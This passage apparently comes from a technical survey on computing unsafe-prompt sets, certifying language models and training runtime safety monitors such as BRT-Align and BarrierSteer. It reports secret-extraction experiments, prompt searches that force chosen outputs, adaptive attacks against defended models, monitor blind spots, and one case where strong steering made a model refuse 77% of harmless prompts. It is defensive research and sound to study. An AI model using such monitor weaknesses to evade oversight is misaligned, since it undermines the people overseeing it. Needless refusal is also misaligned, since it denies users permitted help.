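Write $p(v \mid s)$ for the probability that the model adds token $v$ to the text $s$. Generation stops at an end marker or at a maximum length. A judge $J$ then reads the answer $y$ and returns 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a program, a trained classifier or a person. The failure probability of a prompt $x$ adds up the probabilities of all its unsafe answers:

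$$q(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,J(y).$$

In principle, one can compute this backward, like a value function. For a finished answer, let $Q$ be the judge's verdict. For unfinished text,

$$Q(s) = \sum_v p(v \mid s)\,Q(sv),$$

where $sv$ is the text $s$ with the token $v$ added. The recursion takes an average instead of a maximum or minimum, because chance picks the next token. In a longer conversation the user also adds text, and an analyst can treat the user like the hostile pilot in the two-aircraft game, taking the maximum of $Q$ over all possible messages at each of the user's turns. What follows mostly concerns one prompt and one answer.

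### Why the set needs a threshold

A language model gives every token a score $z_v$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{z_v} / \sum_w e^{z_w}$. An exponential is never zero, so every token, and therefore every possible answer, has a positive probability after any text. Any prompt can therefore get an unsafe answer, so the may-reach set contains every prompt, even "What is the capital of France?". The must-reach set is empty because every prompt can also get a safe answer.

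Many of these probabilities are too small to matter. If an unsafe answer has 50 tokens and each has a probability of $10^{-4}$, the whole answer has a probability of $10^{-200}$. A computer may round some of them to zero, but a safety claim shouldn't depend on that.

The useful object is the set of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$U_\tau = \{x : q(x) > \tau\}.$$

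*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) uses this definition for models that might reveal a secret: a model passes if no prompt in a stated domain has a leak probability above $\tau$.

Calculating $U_\tau$ requires using the values of $Q$ at each step back, whereas the sets in earlier sections could be found by stepping back from one set to the next. Knowing how likely a text is to continue into $U_\tau$ isn't enough to tell whether the text itself belongs there. Suppose $\tau = 0.05$ and two unfinished texts each have a 50% chance of continuing into $U_\tau$ and are otherwise certain to end safely. If the first text's unsafe continuation has a failure probability of 0.06, the text's own failure probability is 0.03, which is below the threshold. If the second text's unsafe continuation always fails, the text's own failure probability is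 0.5, which is above it.

### What the decoding rule changes

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has exactly one answer, $q(x)$ is 0 or 1, and the unsafe set is an ordinary preimage. Top-p sampling, a common form of truncated sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches $p$ and samples only from those. Some prompts then have a failure probability of exactly zero, so the may-reach set no longer has to contain every prompt.

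Suppose a model starts its answer with either "Sure", always followed by unsafe text, or "Sorry", always followed by a refusal. The table gives the failure probability for three prompts.

| Model's probability of "Sure" | Greedy | Top-p with $p = 0.9$ | Full sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The middle prompt is safe under greedy decoding but fails 40% of the time under either kind of sampling, so a result for one decoding rule doesn't carry over to another.

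### Too many prompts to list

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ prompts of length 20. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need $10^{91}$ seconds. The universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

Listing every prompt works on small domains. Feng and Stiller fine-tuned made-up 16-character secrets into two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and trained the models to refuse to reveal them. They then tested each secret with a prompt template that had four parts and eight options for each part, running all 4,096 combinations. Under greedy decoding, 30 of the 48 pairings of a secret with a model version leaked the secret on at least one prompt.

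In 13 of the 30 leaking cases, at most seven of the 4,096 prompts revealed the secret. A tester who tried 256 random prompts would, on average, find no leak in 41% of the 30 cases. If only one prompt leaks, the tester would have to try 3,892 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Even a complete list holds only for one way of running the model. When Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, the verdict changed for 342 of the 2,658 prompts that leaked in at least one of the two runs. One of the 48 overall verdicts also changed. The likely cause is rounding, since the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Repeating the single-prompt run in the same order reproduced every output exactly.

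A huge number of prompts isn't fatal in itself. The rule $d \le 80$ covers infinitely many positions of a car, and Feng and Stiller give a case where something similar works for text. In an attention layer, the model takes a weighted average of values from the tokens in the text. Suppose a model has a single attention head, with a fixed final token that determines how it weighs the others, and its answer is unsafe when

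$$\beta + \frac{\sum_i b_i v_i}{\sum_i b_i} > 0.$$

Here $b_i > 0$ is the weight of the token at position $i$, $v_i$ is its value and $\beta$ is a constant. Multiplying by the positive denominator gives $\sum_i b_i(v_i + \beta) > 0$. Each term depends on only one token, so the worst prompt has the worst token at each position. For 20 positions, two million evaluations are enough to determine whether any of the $10^{100}$ possible prompts satisfies the inequality.

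The method still works if earlier layers attend only to short stretches of text. It fails with two attention layers that each attend to the whole prompt, because each value in the second layer depends on many tokens. Large language models have dozens of such layers. Feng and Stiller prove that certification is co-NP-complete with two of them, so no fast general method is known.

### Bounds loosen through attention and depth

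The linear relaxations that work for ReLU networks are much looser for attention, because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If $x$ and $y$ each lie between −1 and 1, even the tightest convex bounds on $xy$ allow any value from −1 to 1 at $x = y = 0$, where the true product is 0. For a ReLU over the same range, the bounds at zero are only 0.5 apart.

The attention weights make this worse because they also come from a softmax. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and each score lies between −5 and 5. The weight on the first token can then be anything from 0.00005 to 0.99995, so the bounds hardly restrict how the head divides its attention.

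The analysis computes each layer's bounds from the previous layer's. If every layer doubled the width of the bounds, 30 layers would widen them about a billionfold. During generation, if the bounds can't establish which of two tokens the model will pick, the analysis has to follow both, and over 100 tokens this could mean $2^{100}$ different texts. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that researchers have so far done little work on verifying transformers, the networks behind most language models.

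### No useful distance between prompts

If a car 60 m from a wall will crash, so will a car 59.9 m away at the same speed. This is why a few flat-sided shapes can describe the car's unsafe set. With a language model, similar prompts can need different answers. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, while a question and its translation may share no tokens and still need the same answer.

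The model turns each token into a vector, so distances between tokens can be measured, but only 100,000 points in that space are tokens. Almost all the vectors in a box around a token are ones that no text produces, and the failures in an outer set computed over the box may all be at those vectors.

Prompts have some structure that a search can use. Feng and Stiller tried a search that favoured template parts it had already seen in leaking prompts. With 256 tries per case, it typically found about 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with an expected 6% for random choice. However, it failed to find any leaks about as often as random choice did, because it had no template parts to favour until it found the first leak.

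### No formula for harm

The failure set for two aircraft is defined by a distance of 500 ft. The judge for a planted secret can be nearly as exact. Feng and Stiller's program removes everything except letters and digits, then looks for the secret's 16 characters. It also checks text in base64, a standard encoding, but it would miss a secret that the model spelled backward. They acknowledge that their formal model excludes any leak that no efficient program can recognise.

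Most harms are harder to define. Whether instructions for making a poison are dangerous depends on whether they would work. If an engineer uses a trained classifier to decide which answers are unsafe, even a perfect calculation finds only the prompts whose answers the classifier rejects, and it has to work backward through the classifier as well as the model. People can judge individual answers, but they disagree, and a proof about $10^{100}$ prompts can't rely on a person to judge each answer.

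### What can be decided at all

Sälzer and Lange's NP-completeness result for ReLU networks assumed a fixed number of inputs. A transformer can in theory accept text of any length, which can make the problem impossible to solve rather than just slow. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether any text makes a given transformer output 1. If 1 means "unsafe", this is the same as asking whether the unsafe set has any members, so computing the exact set would also answer their question.

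No algorithm can determine, for every transformer in a class that theorists commonly study, whether the transformer accepts any text. The proof uses puzzles in which neighbouring tiles have to match. For each puzzle, there is a transformer that reads a list of tiles and uses attention to find each tile's neighbours and check that they match. This transformer accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and no algorithm can determine that for every puzzle.

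*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for much simpler transformers, with two softmax layers and no information about word order. These transformers can test whether the number of times each token occurs satisfies a polynomial equation. For example, one might accept only texts in which the counts of three tokens satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. The result follows because no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

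Real models have a limited context and work with a fixed number of bits, and either limit makes the question decidable.

| Length of prompt | Precision | Does any unsafe prompt exist? |
|---|---|---|
| unlimited | exact, or growing slowly with length | undecidable |
| unlimited | fixed number of bits | decidable, but at least NEXPTIME-hard |
| at most $n$, with $n$ written in digits | any | NEXPTIME-complete |
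| at most $n$, with $n$ itself counted in the problem's size | any | NP-complete |

NEXPTIME contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The last two rows differ only in how they measure the size of the problem. For example, a limit of 1,000,000 tokens takes seven digits to write but allows prompts a million tokens long.

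With fixed precision but no context limit, the shortest unsafe prompt can be extremely long. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) describes a transformer that accepts only texts listing every number from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a symbol after each. With $N$ binary digits instead of four, the list has $2^N$ entries and can represent a computer's memory. A computer with that much memory can run for around $2^{2^N}$ steps before it stops, so a small transformer that checks every step may accept only texts of about that length. At $N = 10$, this number is above $10^{300}$. For the transformers in the paper, in which each position attends to exactly one other, deciding whether any text is accepted is EXPSPACE-complete, and the best known algorithms take doubly exponential time. A context limit rules out failures that exist only at such lengths.

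The answer also needs a length limit. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers which write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation. So without a limit, no algorithm could always tell whether such a model will ever write a particular word, even for a single known prompt. Changing the architecture doesn't avoid these problems. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) studies models that replace attention with a running memory, and also restricts them to bounded context and fixed-width arithmetic to make the question decidable.

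A probability threshold makes certification even harder. Feng and Stiller show that proving a whole domain safe is co-NP-complete under greedy decoding. For any fixed threshold between 0 and 1, it is complete for a larger class, co-NP$^{\mathrm{PP}}$, because the proof has to cover every prompt and account for all the random outcomes of each one. Accounting for those outcomes resembles counting the unsafe inputs to a ReLU network, which is #P-hard. If the model makes only one random choice, at the end, from a table of answer probabilities, the problem is in co-NP again. Top-p sampling at every token doesn't simplify the problem this way, because each random choice affects the computation that follows.

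These results concern the worst case, like the hardness results for ReLU networks, and they also assume idealised models. A particular trained model might therefore be easier to analyse.

### A certified set for one word

Albool and Shoukry's BernBRS, which bounds a set from both inside and outside, comes closest to a certified set for a language model. It replaces ReLUs with Bernstein polynomials, whose coefficients on an interval bound their values there. For example, $z^2$ has the coefficients 0, 0 and 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, and 0, 0 and 0.25 on the first half of it. The coefficients also give two parallel lines that enclose the curve. Halving the interval reduces the gap between these lines by a factor of four, from 0.5 to 0.125.

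The gap in the final bounds is the sum of each neuron's gap times the output's sensitivity to that neuron. BernBRS can use this sum to find the neurons that cause most of the looseness, then restrict several of them at once to the narrow ranges where nearly all inputs fall. Splitting $p$ neurons this way makes at most $2p + 1$ pieces, while splitting every range into three independently would make $3^p$.

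Albool and Shoukry measured how this scales on image classifiers. Each test covered a box of small changes to one image, and they chose the target so that the true set filled about half of the box. An outer set with a relative volume of 2 therefore excludes nothing. The table shows average results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each. Training A limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink its input, while training B rewards tight bounds on the output.

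| Network | Change per input value | Inner set, share of true set | Outer set, relative volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 100, training A | 0.02 | 80% | 1.2 | 7 s |
| 4 layers of 500, training A | 0.03 | 48% | 1.5 | 137 s |
| 2 layers of 100, training B | 0.02 | 43% | 1.5 | 7 s |
| 4 layers of 500, training B | 0.03 | 2% | 2.0 | 88 s |

The largest network has 2.3 million parameters, and at that size the certified sets are almost useless for one of the two training methods. No run on images took longer than 176 seconds, so more computing time might tighten the sets.

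For text, Albool and Shoukry trained TinyBERT, a small transformer with four blocks, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They then replaced its last block and classifier with a "student", a smaller Bernstein network trained to give the same answers. The student agreed with TinyBERT on 99.2% of the test sentences. They left the first three blocks unchanged, and the certification does not cover them.

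They then let one word in each of 43 sentences vary and kept the rest fixed. At the last block, each word is a vector of 312 numbers, so the input set was a box in 312 dimensions. With only one free word, the attention scores are linear in that vector. The remaining products can be rewritten exactly as differences of squares, which are polynomials, since $ab = \big(\tfrac{a+b}{2}\big)^2 - \big(\tfrac{a-b}{2}\big)^2$. The resulting network had four layers and 1,395 neurons.

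The target was the correct label, so the inner set contains replacements that provably keep that label. Across the 43 sentences, 6,321 candidate words fell inside the boxes. BernBRS certified 6,320 of them for the student and left one undecided. Albool and Shoukry then ran TinyBERT itself on all 6,321 modified sentences, and the label never changed.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The boxes held about 147 words per sentence, out of 21,619 candidates, and none of those words changed the label, so the test did not show whether the method can separate harmless words from harmful ones. The proof also covers only the student, and Albool and Shoukry say that its link to TinyBERT is empirical. A chatbot would have many free words, and it generates an answer instead of choosing one of two labels.

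### Why injectivity doesn't give the set

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states, the vectors inside the model that represent the text so far. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final hidden states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different final hidden states, so randomly chosen weights do too, with probability one. Ordinary gradient training doesn't change this.

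Their algorithm, SipIt, uses this fact to recover a prompt from its hidden states. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt can recover the tokens in order. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the matching state, then keeps that token and moves on to the next. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most two million tries, compared with up to $10^{100}$ for trying whole prompts. On GPT-2 Small, SipIt exactly recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each.

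But SipIt starts from the hidden states of a prompt that somebody has already run, while computing the unsafe set starts from an output. The map from hidden states to outputs is not injective. With $10^{100}$ prompts and 100,000 possible next tokens, greedy decoding must produce at least one token after $10^{95}$ or more of the prompts. An analyst could describe the region of hidden states that produce an unsafe token, but nearly all the vectors in that region belong to no prompt, and SipIt can't list the ones that do. SipIt also needs the hidden state at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last position's hidden state to future work.

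The injectivity theorem implies that no two prompts share a final hidden state, so an analyst cannot simplify the problem by checking one state for many prompts.

### Which outputs prompts can reach

Other researchers start with an output and ask whether any prompt produces it. Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of a passage so that a chosen token would come next under greedy decoding. For the token that actually came next in the article, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time on all three models they tested. For the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. On Falcon-7B, it succeeded 46% of the time for tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary. Sometimes adding four or fewer tokens turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely.

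Each successful search finds a member of the target token's preimage, which proves that the preimage isn't empty. A search can fail even when the preimage has members, because Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about $10^{48}$ ten-token prefixes, too many to try. The true percentages could therefore be higher. These experiments also controlled only a single token, while a harmful answer usually needs many.

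Bhargava and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for an output to be unreachable, but only for one attention layer, not a whole model. The condition is that the fixed text moves the layer's output too far from the desired one for $k$ added tokens to correct. The correction is at most proportional to $k$, but the bound contains a factor $e^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ grows with the layer's weights and the size of the token vectors. At $\alpha = 10$ this factor is about 22,000, so the theorem may rule out very few outputs.

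Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GENCTRL*, sample prompts instead of optimising them, and measure a property of the output, such as its length or whether it is toxic. Suppose the property has $N$ possible values. To see every value that occurs with probability at least $p$, with confidence $1 - \delta$, it is enough to draw

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

samples, and at least $N$. For two values, $p = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives 5,296.

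They call a system controllable over a set of values if the user can reach every one from any starting prompt, and they found that models seldom met this standard even on simple tasks. This doesn't contradict Bhargava and colleagues, who searched for the single best prefix for each passage and token. The difference matters for safety because an attacker can also search for the best prompt. The sampling guarantee doesn't cover outcomes with a probability below $p$ under the chosen distribution of prompts, and if only a few carefully built prompts produce an unsafe answer, its probability would be below almost any practical $p$.

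## Learned unsafe-state monitors for language models

Computing a chatbot's unsafe set exactly is infeasible, but a neural network can learn to estimate, while the chatbot is still writing, whether its answer will end up unsafe. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, train a value function for this purpose, much as roboticists do. Their system, BRT-Align (named after the backward reachable tube), can raise an alarm partway through an answer or change the model's internal vectors to alter the answer.

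### How BRT-Align works

The exact state of a language model partway through an answer is its key–value cache, which holds vectors for every token so far at every layer. The cache grows with each token, so Karnik and Bansal replace it with a single latent state $z_t$, the output of layer 20 at the latest token. They also assume greedy decoding.

The failure set comes from an existing classifier that detects offensive language and learned to do so from about 58 million tweets. If $c_t$ is the classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive, then $\ell(z_t) = 0.5 - c_t$, and the value is the lowest $\ell$ over the rest of the answer:

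$$V(z_t) = \min_{t \le \tau \le T} \ell(z_\tau).$$

Karnik and Bansal ran each language model on prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 prompts on harmful topics, and recorded the vectors and scores. They trained a network with hidden layers of 16,384 and 64 neurons to estimate $V$. The main version uses the discounted safety recursion from the section on learned approximations, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and no maximum over actions. A simpler version is trained without the recursion to predict the finished answer's score from each vector recorded during generation.

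As with robots, discounting can hide distant failures. If an insult at the end of an answer lowers $\ell$ from 0.4 to −0.1, even a perfectly trained network would give no warning 23 or more tokens before the insult.

The monitor raises an alarm when the estimated value is zero or less. When the value is at or below a threshold $\alpha$, the steering rule draws random vectors from a ball of radius $R$, tries adding each to $z_t$, and keeps the one that gives the highest estimated value.

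### Detection

Karnik and Bansal tested five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They used the BeaverTails test prompts and two datasets not used in training, RealToxicity and UltraSafety. For comparison, they retrained two earlier methods, SaP and RE-Control. SaP encloses the safe vectors in a polytope. RE-Control learns a value function for the safety of the finished answer and follows its gradient. The table shows the results for Llama2-7b.

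| Method | Unsafe completions flagged | Safe completions passed |
|---|---|---|
| SaP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |
| BRT-Align, with recursion | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| BRT-Align, simpler version | 96.0% | 84.0% |

A monitor that flags everything or nothing may just have a badly chosen threshold, so the first two rows are weak baselines. RE-Control and the simpler version of BRT-Align both predict the score of the finished answer, so the large difference between them probably comes from how the networks were trained, not from reachability.

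The recursion caught slightly more unsafe completions than the simpler version but raised more false alarms. Its first correct alarm also came earlier, at token 7 to 12 on average, depending on the model, compared with token 10 to 29 for the simpler version. But moving the simpler version's alarm threshold above zero would also give earlier warnings and more false alarms, so these results don't show how much the recursion itself contributes.

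Karnik and Bansal state that the recursive version anticipates harmful completions 7–10 tokens in advance on average, but their published figures are token positions counted from the start of the answer. An alarm at token 8 gives 32 tokens of warning if the harmful text starts at token 40, and none if it starts at token 6.

Such early alarms could also mean that the network mostly detects provocative prompts. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) raises this concern about internal monitors in general and reports negative results for three methods on three model families. One could test for this by comparing safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, but not with greedy decoding, which gives only one answer per prompt.

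### How many alarms are correct

The share of correct alarms depends on how often the model produces unsafe text. On the BeaverTails test prompts, about 14% of Llama2-7b's completions were unsafe. At that rate, 140 of 1,000 completions would be unsafe, and the recursive monitor would flag 138 of them. It would also flag 215 of the 860 safe ones, so only 39% of its alarms would be correct.

| Unsafe completions | Alarms per 1,000 | Correct alarms | Share correct |
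|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 353 | 138 | 39% |
| 1% | 257 | 10 | 4% |

Ordinary users ask far fewer provocative questions than BeaverTails contains, so the second row is probably closer to everyday use. For half the alarms to be correct at that row's rate, the monitor would have to pass about 99% of safe completions instead of 75%. The absence of an alarm is much more informative than an alarm, since even at the 14% rate, only about 0.3% of the completions that raise no alarm would be unsafe.

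An operator who stopped the model at every alarm would cut off a quarter of all safe answers. A false alarm does less harm if the operator steers the model instead, because the user still gets an answer.

### Steering

On prompts whose normal answers were offensive, steering with the recursive version made between 54% (Falcon-7B) and 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of the answers inoffensive, compared with 12–40% for SaP and 17–48% for RE-Control. The steered answers were less coherent. One from Llama2-7b included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Karnik and Bansal measured coherence by the similarity between the vectors for the prompt and the answer, which on Ministral-8B was 0.42 with BRT-Align and 0.55 with SaP.

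Results over all prompts, safe and unsafe, are less impressive:

| Model | Unsafe without steering | Unsafe with steering | Net reduction | Unsafe cases made safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% | 3.2% | 60% | 85% |
| Llama2-7b | 9.9% | 4.1% | 59% | 73% |
| Ministral-8B | 7.5% | 3.4% | 55% | 69% |
| Falcon-7B | 3.9% | 3.0% | 23% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.9% | 1.7% | 11% | 67% |

Steering probably also made some safe answers offensive, since the monitor raises so many false alarms. If steering only improved answers, the last two columns would be much closer together. The two sets of results aren't perfectly comparable, because the figures for all prompts come from one training run and the last column averages five runs.

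Karnik and Bansal used the same classifier to define failure during training and to evaluate the steered answers. They also chose $\alpha$ and $R$ using the BeaverTails test set, so the results on that dataset are probably somewhat optimistic.

The steering rule searches for the highest value in the ball, not the smallest sufficient change, although the paper describes the steering as a minimal change. For Qwen2-1.5B, the chosen radius was 100, while the longest layer-20 vector had a length of only 80. A change of that size can move the vector into a region far from the training data, where the value network's estimates are least reliable.

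### Is failure inevitable inside the set?

Karnik and Bansal train a value function that assumes no control, so a zero or negative value predicts a harmful completion if nothing steers the model. They write that the harmful completion is then inevitable, which fits their formal definition but not the trained function. The formal definition includes only states from which every possible control leads to failure. In the braking-car example, it corresponds to the 40 m from which no driver can stop, while the trained function corresponds to the 80 m that the gentle policy needs. Karnik and Bansal's steering results confirm that many of the flagged failures were avoidable.

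A quarter of Llama2-7b's safe completions triggered an alarm, so an alarm doesn't mean that failure is inevitable without steering. Some of these alarms may result from the scoring. If the classifier rates an answer as offensive halfway through but acceptable once finished, the tube includes it, while the test counts it as safe. The rest are errors by the network, and the method doesn't bound their size or frequency.

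The prediction also holds only for greedy decoding, but most chatbots sample their answers. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that four open models gave no harmful answers under greedy decoding, yet the models' estimated probabilities of a harmful continuation differed by two orders of magnitude.

A more basic problem is that the classifier detects only offensive language, so the failure set excludes polite, accurate instructions for making a poison. The classifier rated 99.2% of Falcon-7B's responses to UltraSafety, a set of 3,000 harmful instructions written as jailbreaks, as safe. It probably based these ratings on the wording of the responses and not on whether they gave dangerous help. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that other harms, such as misinformation and encouragement of self-harm, would need other classifiers.

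### Is one vector enough?

$z_t$ may not be a complete state, because the model's next token depends on the whole cache and $z_t$ is only one vector from it. The injectivity result in the previous section suggests that different texts almost always produce different vectors, so the missing information may be recoverable from $z_t$ in principle. But a value network learns from a limited number of examples, so it can predict well only if similar vectors have similar futures.

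In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a way to measure how many safe examples a robot's safety filter must refuse in order to reject every unsafe one. If a safe situation and an unsafe one share a latent state, a filter that uses only that latent state must treat them alike. Exact matches almost never occur in recorded data, so they group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 200 of 1,000 safe examples are in such cells, the overlap is 20%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 200 to reject every unsafe example.

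The same count on layer-20 vectors could help explain BRT-Align's false alarms. A large overlap would suggest that the vectors mix safe and unsafe answers, while a small overlap would suggest that a better network could separate them. The result depends on cell size, so it is most useful for comparing layers or encoders at the same cell size.

Mootz and colleagues also set the filter's threshold by conformal calibration, using held-out unsafe examples. If new unsafe examples come from the same distribution, the filter accepts one with probability at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 1\%$, calibration requires at least 99 held-out examples. BRT-Align has no such step, although one would be easy to add.

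Adjusting a monitor's threshold cannot make up for information missing from the latent state. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax overheated. A filter that used only an ordinary camera failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera succeeded every time. A simple classifier using the ordinary images was 87% accurate, but mostly because safe images were common. The researchers estimated that these images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot.

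### BarrierSteer and its guarantee

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, which uses control barrier functions instead of a reachable set. A barrier function $b(h)$ is positive or zero on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the other. The method limits how fast $b$ can fall, so it doesn't need to predict the rest of the answer.

Tran and colleagues train $b$ on layer-20 vectors. They label every token in a harmful answer "unsafe", including harmless words near the beginning, so the barrier, like the simpler version of BRT-Align, has to learn early signs of harm. The labels come from a classifier that judges whether an answer gives harmful help, so the failure set is much broader than offensive language.

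Normally the vector moves from $h_{t-1}$ to $h_t$ when the model adds a token. If $h_t$ is on the unsafe side, BarrierSteer replaces this change with the closest change $u$ that satisfies

$$\nabla b(h_t)\cdot u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the steering strength. An explicit formula gives $u$, so steering adds only 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for SaP. When there are several barriers, for example one for each category of harm, a smooth function that never exceeds the lowest of them combines them into one.

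According to the paper's theorem, which holds near the current vector, this update keeps a safe vector safe and moves an unsafe one exponentially towards the safe set. This movement can be very slow. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the setting for the main results, the violation shrinks by about 1% per token and takes 69 tokens to halve. A short answer that starts unsafe could therefore satisfy the theorem and stay unsafe throughout.

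The theorem also assumes that the vector moves smoothly and that $u$ fully determines its motion. In a real model, the next vector comes from the next token and the cache, and one token can completely change the meaning. Tran and colleagues say that the guarantee depends on whether the learned barriers capture the intended property, and that it isn't a strict worst-case guarantee for the generated text.

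The experimental evidence is stronger. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. BarrierSteer's training data included the nine standard attack methods, but not the harmful requests in the test or the adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Standard attacks: before, after | Adaptive attack: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5%, 0.0% | 70%, 53% |
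| Ministral-8B | 51.2%, 0.8% | 74%, 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1%, 1.3% | 72%, 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9%, 0.7% | 62%, 25% |

SaP did fairly well here, cutting the success rate of standard attacks on Qwen2-1.5B to 5.4%. This supports the suspicion that it flagged almost every completion in Karnik and Bansal's test because of the set-up.

BarrierSteer also lowered Qwen2-1.5B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 25% to 13%. The other three models lost less than two points. Stronger steering reduced the adaptive attack's success on Qwen2-1.5B to about 3%, but the model then refused 77% of the harmless prompts in an over-refusal test, up from 28% without steering.

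In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove the stronger result that a vector starting far enough inside the safe set always stays at least a chosen margin from the boundary. Their proof covers an idealised transformer with continuous depth, an unlimited control on the first token and a smooth toxicity score. They state that the guarantee applies to this model and score, not to a deployed language model.

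### When the failure is a crash or an empty bank account

A language model that controls something can cause harm even if its text is inoffensive. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines failure by the effects of the model's actions. For a simulated car, $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total.

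In one shopping task, the cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. Llama-3.1-8B first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. With two removals left, the cheapest cart it could still reach held items at $34.00 and $16.99, for a total of $50.99. The third removal therefore made failure unavoidable, although nothing had been bought yet. A filter that checks only the wording of each action would have no basis for flagging the removal of a $14.47 item.

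The guardrail ReGuard is a small language model trained in simulators with the same kind of safety recursion. It reads the full text description of the situation, estimates whether a proposed action leaves a way to stay safe, and supplies a replacement if it doesn't. The replacement matters because refusing to act doesn't keep a moving car from hitting an obstacle ahead.

When ReGuard drove the car itself, it reached the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A version with access to the car's true position failed in 13%. In the shopping task, ReGuard and GPT-4o each stayed within budget from seven of eight starting carts, and Llama-3.1-8B did so from five.

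ReGuard's monitor is much worse at recognising danger than its overall scores suggest. Pandya and colleagues count "safe" as the positive result, so the monitor's true-negative rate of 56% means it classified 44% of unsafe actions as safe. It overestimated how well its own replacement actions could recover. By contrast, BRT-Align catches nearly all the failures it can define but raises many false alarms.

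Measuring failure in the world removes the need for a classifier of harmful text, but it requires a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of each action. Pandya and colleagues note that many agent tasks have no such simulator. The text the agent reads can also omit something important, as the ordinary camera did with the hot wax.

### Checking actions without analysing the language model

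For a robot, the filter can treat the language model as a black box and analyse only the motion. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) does this with GPT-4o steering a small wheeled robot. The model proposes a few moves at a time. The filter uses recorded motion data, instead of equations, to compute a forward outer set, which contains everywhere those moves could take the robot. If this set touches an obstacle, the filter adjusts the moves. If that fails, it falls back on the previous safe plan, which ends with the robot at rest.

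The robot always has a safe plan, however bad the language model's suggestions are. The proof is by induction. The robot starts with a safe plan, and at every step it either gets a new safe plan or keeps the old one. In the tests, the robot had no collisions, and each check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds.

The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still, that the robot senses all of them instantly, and that the filter has a correct upper bound on how sharply the motion can change with the state and action. Hafez and colleagues estimate that bound from data. Apart from noise, the steepest change in a finite set of recordings can't exceed the true maximum and may fall short of it, which could make the outer set too small.

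Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, apply a backward calculation to software agents. They replace the agent's whole transcript with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write to protected files and whether a user has confirmed the change. This leaves a small number of states. Failure means that the agent has carried out an irreversible harmful action. If $D(s)$ is the list of actions the filter permits in state $s$, the highest possible probability of failure within $k$ steps is

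$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

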